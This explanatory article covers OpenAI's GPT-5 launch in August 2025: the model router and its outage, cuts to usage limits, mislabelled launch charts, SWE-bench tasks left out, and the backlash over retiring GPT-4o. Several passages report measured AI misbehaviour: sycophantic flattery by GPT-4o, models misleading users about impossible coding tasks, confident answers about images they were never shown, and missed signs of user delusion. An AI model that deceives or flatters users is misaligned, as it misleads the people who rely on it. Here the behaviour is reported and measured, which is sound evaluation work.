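# OpenAI's GPT-5 launch of August 2025 and Sam Altman's admissions of error

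## What did OpenAI launch on 7 August 2025, and what did it replace?

GPT-5 is a family of large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate more of it. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 7 August 2025 and made it ChatGPT's default the same day. Most users lost access to every older model in ChatGPT as soon as GPT-5 reached their account. The launch went badly. The part of the system that chose a model for each question broke, charts in the launch video were wrong, subscribers objected to tight usage limits, and many people wanted the previous default, GPT-4o, back. Within a week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly acknowledged mistakes and reversed several decisions. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

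### ChatGPT before the launch

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that summer, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*. Most paid nothing. The Plus plan cost $20 a month and the Pro plan $200, and organisations could buy Team, Enterprise or Edu plans. Developers could separately pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software through its API.

Subscribers chose a model by hand from a menu called the model picker, but the model names were hard for non-enthusiasts to understand. GPT-4o and o4-mini, for example, had similar names but were different kinds of model. GPT-4o was a fast model, which starts answering almost immediately. The o-series, including o4-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That makes them better at mathematics, code and other tasks with many steps, but also slower and more expensive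 to run. When OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, Plus and Team subscribers could send it only 30 messages a week, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*.

In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) observed that many users never chose another model from the menu. They stayed on GPT-4o, by then a year old, and so missed what the newer models could do. Altman's figures are consistent with this. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Lack of access does not fully explain the low figure for free users, since OpenAI had given them a small reasoning model, o3-mini, in January 2025.

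"We hate the model picker as much as you do," Altman wrote in February 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He promised that GPT-5 would incorporate o3, then OpenAI's upcoming reasoning model, and would determine whether to think for a long time.

### How GPT-5 chose a model

GPT-5, launched in August, joined the two kinds of model in one system without merging them. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking for harder ones, and a router that picks between them for each message. OpenAI said it planned to combine everything into a single model in the near future.

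The router works in three steps:

1. It assesses the message on four counts: the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools such as web search, and any explicit instruction from the user, for example "think hard about this".
2. It passes the message to the fast model or to GPT-5 Thinking.
3. If the user has already reached the usage limit, meaning the number of messages the plan allows in a set period, a smaller "mini" version of the model answers instead.

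OpenAI keeps training the router on how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and how often answers prove correct. If someone gets a fast answer and then switches manually to GPT-5 Thinking, for example, that suggests a routing mistake. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI has not published the router's architecture. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how it weighs the quality of an answer against the cost of producing it. The router raised costs by increasing reasoning use to 7% among free users and 24% among Plus subscribers, and in December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

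How soon a user fell back to a mini model depended on the plan. These were the allowances at launch, which BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) took from OpenAI's support page:

| Plan | Price per month | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 10 messages every 5 hours | 1 message a day |
| Plus | $20 | 80 messages every 3 hours | 200 messages a week |
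| Pro | $200 | Unlimited, barring abuse | Unlimited, barring abuse |

If a Plus subscriber asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the router should send this to the fast model, because the request is short and simple, needs no tools and doesn't ask for careful thought. She then pastes in two rental contracts and asks which is cheaper over three years if rents rise 4% a year and she may have to leave early. The router should choose GPT-5 Thinking for this, because the answer takes several dependent calculations. If it doesn't, she can add "think hard about this" or select GPT-5 Thinking from the picker, which was much shorter than before but still available to paying users. Messages she sends by selecting GPT-5 Thinking herself count toward a weekly limit of 200, but automatic switches don't. If she has already sent 80 messages in the past three hours, a mini model handles the contracts, however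 hard the question is.

The single name users saw therefore covered many models. In the system card, the technical document that accompanied the launch, OpenAI calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, and lists a mini version of each. Pro and Team subscribers also got GPT-5 Pro, a setting of the reasoning model that uses extra computing power to work in parallel. Developers could bypass the router and call the reasoning model through the API, in three sizes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought that releasing several models at once under one name caused a lot of confusion, even though GPT-5 was meant to end the confusion of the model picker.

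### The eight retired models

OpenAI's launch post named five models that GPT-5 replaced as the default, and mentioned o3-pro's replacement separately. According to the release notes of 7 August, as Willison quoted them, GPT-5 replaced eight models in all, and each existing conversation would reopen in the "closest GPT-5 equivalent".

| Retired model | What it was | Old chats reopened in |
|---|---|---|
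| GPT-4o | Fast model, the default | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Fast model specialising in code | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Small fast model | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Very large chat model, in preview | GPT-5 |
| o4-mini | Small reasoning model | GPT-5 |
| o4-mini-high | o4-mini with more reasoning | GPT-5 |
| o3 | Main reasoning model | GPT-5 Thinking |
| o3-pro | o3 with more computing per answer | GPT-5 Pro (Pro and Team only) |

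The o4-mini rows are odd because the system card lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as that model's successor, but old chats reopened in plain GPT-5, where the router determined whether the model used reasoning. Subscribers who had deliberately picked a reasoning model lost that choice without changing any settings.

OpenAI gave no notice period before removing the old models. Each account lost them when GPT-5 reached it. Altman posted on launch day that the rollout had reached 20% of paid users, so the change spread over days. Enterprise and Edu customers were to follow on 14 August, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its long-awaited flagship model GPT-5*.

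OpenAI retired the older models from ChatGPT but not from the API, so developers could still use them. Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could switch the old models back on in their settings, and BGR reported the same setting for Team and Enterprise customers. The technology journalist Joanna Stern writes in *GPT-5 and When Your Favorite AI Dies* that she asked about this at OpenAI's press briefing the day before the launch, and a spokeswoman told her that the company planned to withdraw the models from Pro users too after 60 days. OpenAI had therefore seen a case for a transition period, but it gave none to Free and Plus users.

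### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI released GPT-5 nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that GPT-5 was running late and straining OpenAI's computing capacity. In April 2025 Altman announced a further delay, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in the meantime.

Altman also kept raising expectations. On a podcast in July, he said that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he could not answer himself, and that he "felt useless relative to the AI" (Business Today, *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions*, 2025). The day before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, without comment. At the press briefing, he likened GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a PhD-level expert" in any topic (BBC, *OpenAI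 claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*).

Altman also cautioned reporters that GPT-5 was not artificial general intelligence (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it 'major upgrade' from previous models*), OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On launch day he wrote that the company could release "much, much smarter models" but had aimed this one at usefulness and low cost for a billion or more people. He later told Fortune (2025) more bluntly why OpenAI had not released its better models: "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity". A cheap, widely available model is reasonable to build, but it is different from what the Death Star picture advertised.

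### Measured gains and first reviews

GPT-5 was a clear improvement by OpenAI's own measurements. With web search on, and on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, its answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and GPT-5 Thinking's were about 80% less likely than o3's. When OpenAI tested honesty by removing the images from questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, fell from 14.5% of replies to under 6% on prompts written to provoke it. OpenAI said in the same post that such reductions can lower user satisfaction.

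GPT-5 scored well on benchmarks but did not lead on all of them. It scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, against 88.9% for o3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, it scored 74.9%, slightly above the 74.5% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 16% on the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, against 9.9% for GPT-5. *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT-5*, from the AI Safety Newsletter, called the model a consolidation of features developed since GPT-4 and found no gain over o3 on several coding benchmarks.

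OpenAI ran the benchmarks in its launch post at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a user might experience. Most ChatGPT messages went to the fast model, which was much less of an advance, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. A free user who had read about a PhD-level expert could therefore get answers that were not obviously better than GPT-4o's.

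That helps to explain why the early reviews diverged. Marc Cieslak, the BBC correspondent who tried GPT-5 before release, found the experience similar to the older chatbot and "more like an evolution than revolution". Mowshowitz judged it a good model but not a great one, and welcomed the drop in errors. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the model was an incremental step on benchmarks and a big gain in ease of use for ordinary people, and that it was disappointing only to those with unrealistic hopes. Willison liked the idea of automatic selection, but already sensed that experienced users resented the less predictable answers. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, gave the harshest verdict. He declared "My work here is truly done" and took the launch as proof that making models larger would not lead to general intelligence. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief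 operating officer, replied that the company's scaling laws, the observed link between computing power and performance, still held.

The available estimates support Lightcap in that dispute, or at least do not support Marcus. The research group Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using estimates of the longest task, measured in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. That length grew 25-fold in the later step and 36-fold in the earlier one. The earlier step also took somewhat longer, since GPT-3 dates from mid-2020, so the length doubled about every six months in both cases. Epoch AI warned that its wider comparison of benchmarks rested on a subjective choice of tests. The newsletter Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* plausibly suggests that the later step felt smaller because, after GPT-4, companies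 released new models almost as soon as they had trained them. Anyone who followed the field was comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old.

### Dates, 7 to 15 August 2025

The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes and announcements, and from posts by Altman that Willison (2025) reproduced. The 10 August date comes from TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* (2025).

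- **7 August:** OpenAI releases GPT-5 and begins retiring eight older models from ChatGPT.
- **7 August:** The router fails for part of the day.
- **8 August:** Altman and the GPT-5 team take questions in a Reddit AMA ("ask me anything") session.
- **8 August:** Altman promises Plus users the return of GPT-4o and doubled GPT-5 limits.
- **10 August:** Altman announces higher reasoning limits for Plus users.
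- **12 August:** OpenAI restores GPT-4o to the model picker for all paid users.
- **12 August:** OpenAI adds a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5.
- **12 August:** OpenAI sets the Plus limit for GPT-5 Thinking at 3,000 messages a week.
- **14 August:** Planned start of access for Enterprise and Edu customers.
- **15 August:** OpenAI gives GPT-5 a warmer default personality.

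## What went wrong with the router, the usage limits and the charts?

### The router outage

On 8 August, the day after the launch, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher", his name for the router, had broken on launch day and was "out of commission for a chunk of the day". As a result, GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber", he said in the post, which Willison (2025) reproduced. He told users it would "seem smarter starting today". He did not say what had failed, for how many hours, how many people it affected, or which model answered while the router was down.

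The fast model most likely answered when the router was down, since it already handled most messages and was cheap enough to run for the rest. If so, easy questions got much the same answers as usual, and only the answers to hard ones got worse. When the router is down, the subscriber with the two rental contracts gets a quick reply that is more likely to be wrong, in the same window and under the same name. She can't see that a different model wrote it, so she concludes that GPT-5 is bad at arithmetic. Before the launch she could have checked. OpenAI had told users of o3 and o4-mini that the top of each response showed which model had produced it.

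A Plus subscriber had few ways around the router fault. Typing "think hard about this" may have done nothing that day, because the phrase is an instruction to the router. Choosing GPT-5 Thinking by hand should still have worked, but each message counted toward her weekly limit of 200.

Wrong answers soon circulated online, and VentureBeat described several. The data scientist Colin Fraser posted screenshots of GPT-5 getting wrong whether 8.888 repeating equals 9 (it doesn't). Another user showed it failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79. Fast models make this kind of mistake even when there is no outage, so the outage may not have caused these errors. If a screenshot doesn't identify the model, readers can't tell whether the router was broken or the model was weak. For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI could test how much of the disappointment Altman's explanation accounted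 for.

OpenAI's status page, where the company logs technical faults, doesn't clearly identify the router outage. IsDown's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025), a copy of the entry for 7 August, describes an incident that lasted about six hours. That would fit "a chunk of the day", but the entry doesn't mention the router, and an error message is a different symptom from a poor answer. OpenAI's *Users encountering rate limit or model not found errors in GPT 5* (2025) covers a little over four hours on 8 August and doesn't mention the router either. The router outage may have been part of the first incident, or OpenAI may not have logged it.

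Heavy traffic is another possible cause of the instability. Altman wrote that API use had about doubled in 24 hours, and VentureBeat counted this as a contributing factor. But Altman mentioned it only as an example of why the rollout was taking longer than planned.

### The decision boundary

In the same post, Altman said that OpenAI was changing how the router's "decision boundary" worked, so that users would get the right model more often. The decision boundary is the threshold at which the router switches from the fast model to GPT-5 Thinking. If OpenAI sets it too high, hard questions stay with the fast model. If OpenAI sets it too low, people wait for long reasoning about trivial questions, and OpenAI pays for the extra computing. This problem was separate from the outage, because a badly placed threshold sends messages to the wrong model even when the router is working.

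So Altman was in effect conceding that the router would have disappointed some people on 7 August even if it had never broken. He didn't say which way OpenAI moved the threshold, but it was probably towards more reasoning, since people were complaining about poor answers. Altman announced on 10 August that reasoning use had risen, which LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Increasing Rate Limits for Reasoning* also covers. That rise can't confirm the direction of the change, because he was comparing GPT-5 with the period before it, when users had to pick a reasoning model themselves.

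In *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose laboratory has studied routing, said that "making it really work is very nontrivial". He compared the task to building a recommendation system as good as Amazon's, which takes many experts years. He also suspected but couldn't confirm that GPT-5's router sometimes sends parts of one query to different models and joins the results, which could introduce contradictions. OpenAI describes a simpler arrangement in which the router picks a model for each message.

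The entrepreneur Anand Chowdhary told Goldman, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." A person who gets an excellent answer one hour and a poor one the next can't reliably judge what the product can do. Some users suspected OpenAI of deliberately passing off cheaper models as better ones. Nothing Altman said about the outage supports that, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because OpenAI hid the model's name.

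William Falcon, chief executive of the AI platform Lightning AI, thought people were upset mainly because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. This is compatible with Altman's account, since even a working router sends most messages to the fast model, which was the smaller advance of the two.

On 8 August, Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. Two days later, in a post that TechRadar quoted, he was still promising to show which model was answering. The manual control arrived on 12 August, when OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", which kept the router, and "Fast" and "Thinking", which bypassed it. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reasonably took this as a sign that automatic selection was not working as OpenAI intended.

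### What Plus subscribers lost

The usage limits made the router's faults more serious for users, because they restricted the only reliable way to bypass the router. The table compares the limits at launch with those before and after. The older figures come from OpenAI's help page and from Android Authority's *GPT-5 usage limitations* (2025).

| Plus plan | Before GPT-5 | 7 August | 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
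| Fast models | GPT-4o: 80 per 3 hours; GPT-4.1: 80 per 3 hours | GPT-5: 80 per 3 hours | GPT-5: 160 per 3 hours |
| Reasoning models, chosen by hand | o3: 100 a week; o4-mini-high: 100 a day; o4-mini: 300 a day | GPT-5 Thinking: 200 a week | GPT-5 Thinking: 3,000 a week |
| Weekly total for reasoning | 2,900 | 200 | 3,000 |

A subscriber who used every allowance in full could therefore send 100 + 700 + 2,100 = 2,900 messages a week to reasoning models before the launch and 200 after it, a cut of 93%. Someone who sent 60 messages to o4-mini-high each working day, well within the old limit, would run out on Thursday morning under the new one. At launch, GPT-5 Thinking then became unavailable until the limit reset.

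The 93% figure overstates the loss for most people, however. Only 100 of the old messages were for o3, and the rest were for versions of o4-mini, a small model. All 200 of the new ones were for the full GPT-5 Thinking, so somebody who had used only o3 got twice as many messages with a better model. Automatic switches to GPT-5 Thinking didn't count towards the 200 either, so a subscriber who relied on the router could in principle get far more reasoning than the limit suggests. But OpenAI had designed the allowance on the assumption that the router would work, and it failed on the first day.

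The old o3 limit is uncertain. Chris Smith of BGR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's Kevin Weil had announced a doubling of o3 limits for Plus, yet the stated limit remained 100 messages a week. If the doubling took effect, the old weekly total was 3,000 messages, and o3 users got no more messages at the launch than they had before.

Subscribers also lost messages on the fast models, though this loss was smaller and easier to miss. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had separate allowances, so a subscriber who used up one could switch to the other and send 160 messages in three hours. GPT-5 replaced both with a single allowance of 80. Android Authority noted that the old system was messy, but that people could often get around a limit by switching models.

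Subscribers noticed the reasoning cut within hours. "ChatGPT literally got worse for every single Plus user today," wrote an X user quoted in Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* (2025). The user objected to the combination of a 200-message weekly limit and a router that seemed to send everything else to a small model. "Every single" is an exaggeration, given what o3 users gained. Neowin also exaggerated the loss by describing the old access to o3 and o4-mini as unlimited, which OpenAI's help page contradicts.

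Users also complained about the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to The Hans India's *GPT-5 Rollout Sparks Backlash from ChatGPT Plus Users*, it stayed at 32,000 tokens for Plus, or roughly 24,000 words. Higher plans had 128,000. This disappointed people with large documents who had expected a new model to handle more. On 12 August Altman said the context limit for GPT-5 Thinking was 196,000 tokens.

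### How OpenAI raised the limits

Altman's first concession, on 8 August, was to double the GPT-5 limit for Plus users as the rollout finished. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), the rollout was complete by the next day for everyone except Enterprise and Edu customers, and the doubled limits applied "through the weekend". The new figure lasted longer than that, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page for a model released in 2026, still lists 160 messages every three hours for Plus subscribers.

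OpenAI took longer to settle the reasoning limit. On 10 August Altman wrote that limits for every class of model would soon be higher than before GPT-5. He said OpenAI was "trying" 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds new ChatGPT third-party tool connectors*, and on 12 August he announced that number as the limit. Subscribers who reached it would move to GPT-5 Thinking mini instead of losing access to reasoning, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash*. The new total was about the same as the old one, but subscribers could now use all of it on the larger model.

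Altman warned in the same announcement that OpenAI might have to change the limits again depending on usage, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade* (2025). Ten days later, Android Authority listed 200 GPT-5 Thinking messages a day and 2,800 a week for the mini version. Those figures conflict with Altman's, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI raised the weekly limit on reasoning messages from 200 to 3,000 in five days, so 200 can't have been the most its computers could handle. The increase probably cost much less than it appears to, because 3,000 messages a week is about 430 a day, and hardly anyone types that many difficult questions. A high limit reassures the many subscribers who will never come near it, and OpenAI pays only for the messages people send. It could have offered the higher limit at launch for the same cost.

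OpenAI was still short of computing power. Altman had suggested giving Plus users a few GPT-5 Pro conversations a month, but on 12 August he said the company did not have the capacity. He also ranked its priorities as paying users first, then the API, then the quality of the free service, so free users stayed at 10 GPT-5 messages every five hours. Android Authority says they could typically send GPT-4o 25 to 50 messages every three hours before the launch, but it gives no source for that range.

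### Two charts with different errors

At least two of the bar charts in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch livestream were wrong. FlowingData, a data visualisation website, found the first about five minutes into the video and the second about half an hour in.

The first chart compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software. The printed numbers were correct, but the bars didn't match them. o3's bar, labelled 69.1%, was the same height as GPT-4o's, labelled 30.8%. The bar for GPT-5 without reasoning, labelled 52.8%, was taller than o3's. The table shows how tall each bar should have been if the bar for GPT-5's full score were 100 millimetres tall.

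| Model | Score | Correct height |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 74.9% | 100 mm |
| o3 | 69.1% | 92 mm |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 52.8% | 70 mm |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 41 mm |

o3's bar should have been 2.24 times as tall as GPT-4o's. By drawing them level, OpenAI made GPT-5's lead over o3 look as large as its lead over GPT-4o. The real gaps were 5.8 and 44.1 percentage points. Anyone who looked at the bars without reading the labels would have taken a modest improvement on a four-month-old model for an enormous one.

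The second chart showed how often models behaved deceptively, so a lower score was better. One of its tests, "coding deception", gave models impossible programming tasks and measured how often they misled the user about them. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0 and o3's was labelled 47.4, yet GPT-5's bar was less than half as tall. The error was probably in the label, because the correct figure for GPT-5 was 16.5, or 35% of o3's, which roughly matches the height of the bar. These rates are high because the test is designed to provoke deception. In conversations typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI measured rates of 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning answers.

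Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Altman called the charts a "mega chart screwup" on X and that OpenAI's official account apologised for an "unintentional chart crime". In the Reddit AMA, Altman wrote of the coding chart, "The numbers here were accurate but we screwed up the bar charts", and added that on another slide "we screwed up numbers". He said that people had been working late and were very tired, and that "human error got in the way". He also said that the accompanying blog post and system card were accurate.

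This explanation fits both slides, since one had the wrong bars and the other had a wrong number, while the blog post had the right figures. The wrong bars flattered GPT-5, but the wrong number counts against deliberate deception because it made GPT-5 appear more deceptive than o3 when it was much less so. Tech.co wrongly says the deception chart made GPT-5 look better than it was.

But tiredness doesn't explain why the heights of the bars didn't match their numbers. Ordinary charting software calculates a bar's height from its value, so somebody must have drawn or adjusted these bars separately, or used a tool that did. FlowingData noted that OpenAI hadn't said whether it made the charts with ChatGPT. Nobody caught the two errors before the presentation, even though viewers could spot them at a glance and the model's selling point was reliability.

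### The 23 missing tasks

OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a weakness in the coding score that drew less notice than the incorrect bars.

OpenAI disclosed this but gave its reason in slightly different ways. The launch post describes the 477 as tasks the company had validated on its own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says in one note that the solutions to the other 23 "did not reliably pass", and in another that the tasks "could not run". The first wording suggests that even a known correct answer sometimes failed the test, so the task couldn't measure a model fairly. The second suggests a simpler technical problem. Both are reasonable grounds for leaving a task out. OpenAI listed all 23 tasks, including seven from the charting library Matplotlib, so that others could check.

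A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved a little over 357. Its score on the full 500 would range from about 71.5% if it failed all 23 missing tasks to about 76.1% if it solved them all. The worst case is very unlikely, because nothing suggests that GPT-5 would have failed all 23 on a computer where they ran properly.

The choice of tasks doesn't affect the comparison with o3, since OpenAI used the same 477 for all its models. OpenAI did give GPT-5 a short prompt stressing that it should check its solutions thoroughly, but reported that the same prompt didn't help o3. The choice could matter more in the comparison with Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, only 0.4 points less than GPT-5. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that leaving out tasks was fairly common, and that Anthropic had used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but that Anthropic's later releases used all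 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16 in its own tests, for reasons such as a task needing network access.

GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks to beat 74.5% on all 500. At its usual success rate, it would have solved about 17. OpenAI's claim to the best score on the benchmark therefore depended on one or two tasks it hadn't run, and the result should be described as a tie.

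## Why did removing GPT-4o cause a backlash, and what happened to the model?

### A tool, a companion and no warning

Some people who lost access to GPT-4o in August 2025 had built their work around it and complained that GPT-5 didn't do the job the same way. Others had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or partner and described its removal as a death. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collects examples of both complaints.

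Losing GPT-4o also caused practical problems. People who use a model every day learn which instructions it follows and where it goes wrong, and they write their prompts to suit. A more capable model may respond differently to those prompts, so they have to learn its habits and revise their prompts again. "I used the 4o model as my partner in my creative business," wrote one user, who called its loss without notice a huge blow. OpenAI had improved GPT-5 most at other kinds of tasks. A Reddit commenter quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay, and pointed out that "not all of us need a pro coding model".

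The other complaint was about losing a relationship. One user, who had named the character they talked to Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Keeping the chat history didn't help, because when users reopened old conversations, GPT-5 answered and sounded different.

The lack of warning made both complaints worse, because users could not finish projects on the old model or test the new one before depending on it. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no notice, although *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* (Edwards, 2025) points out that the company gives developers advance notice before it withdraws a model from the API.

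OpenAI must have been at least partly aware of users' attachment. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. In a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Altman wrote that the company had been tracking attachment to its models "for the past year or so". OpenAI seems to have misjudged how users would react to losing GPT-4o.

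The launch livestream made this worse. Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry* describes an employee showing how GPT-5 could write a eulogy for the outgoing models, with the retirement mentioned only in passing. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) says OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Both accounts could be right if the demonstration compared the two models' writing. In either case, it was a poor way to tell people who thought of GPT-4o as a friend that it was being retired.

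### What users posted

Protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and coded each one. About 13% expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o, about 27% expressed attachment, and 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories. All the posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the views of a small and committed group, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief.

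Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private disappointment into protest about users' rights. A program searched the posts for words about lost choice and words about rights, consent and fair treatment. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the rest. Among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", it appeared in 51.6%. Posts that mentioned lost choice did not clearly differ from the rest in their use of language about grief and friendship.

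That last figure comes from 31 posts, 16 of which used rights language, and the whole result depends on them. Lai's percentages imply that about 83 posts mentioned lost choice. Only about 7 of the other 52 used rights language, or 13%, which is no higher than the rate among posts that never mentioned choice. So the study supports the less surprising claim that a few people who felt forced also talked about rights, but not that losing a choice generally leads people to do so.

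Japanese-speaking users may have been more attached to GPT-4o than English-speaking users, or at least more open about it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers joked and argued more. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese emphasis on relationships, but the study didn't test that explanation, and 150 posts found by keyword aren't a representative sample of users in either language.

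Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, and covers the movement until March 2026. Some posts gave reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two. Of these posts, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement. Only 11% cited the personal support and working history that users had built up with the model.

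In 46% of posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% in which they wanted continued access to GPT-4o. Few people discussed moving to another service. Lai also noticed this and plausibly suggests that someone who believes her companion exists only inside GPT-4o can't take it to a competitor.

Wu's percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini coded the posts, and Wu has so far checked only its coding of reasons, not of themes or demands. On 200 posts, its agreement with one human coder was moderate to good.

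*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) comes closer to showing how ordinary users felt than studies of a protest hashtag can, since people content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI and used a language model to classify the sentiment of those that mentioned a single AI model. They then compared equal periods before and after each release. Around GPT-5's release (7,588 posts before and 9,106 after), the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5.

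This was the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study with enough posts to judge. The rise in negative posts was bigger for GPT-3.5, but only 47 posts preceded that release. The share of negative Reddit posts about OpenAI had already been growing by about half a percentage point a month over three years, far too slowly to explain a ten-point jump. The complaints that grew most were about removed features, forced upgrades and declining performance. However, Reddit's AI communities attract enthusiasts, and 86% of the OpenAI posts came from just one of them, r/ChatGPT.

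### Had GPT-5 lost its empathy?

OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less agreeable. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. For GPT-5, it added training examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and taught the model not to. Sycophantic replies fell by more than half on OpenAI's test, but the test used prompts written to provoke such replies, so it doesn't show how often either model flattered people in ordinary conversation. OpenAI also described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" and sparing with emojis, so users who had enjoyed GPT-4o's enthusiasm were bound to notice the change.

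OpenAI also had a more serious concern about GPT-4o. Three days before launching GPT-5, it admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether newer models really were less empathetic. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Each model went through every conversation five times, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies out of 10.

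| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at spotting danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

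This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, not the full model that replaced GPT-4o for most conversations. Michael Keeman's own company owns the scoring tool, and nobody has yet checked its scores against human experts. The judge also gave most conversations around 9 for empathy, which left little room to show a difference. Users may have missed playfulness or a familiar turn of phrase, which the scale doesn't measure.

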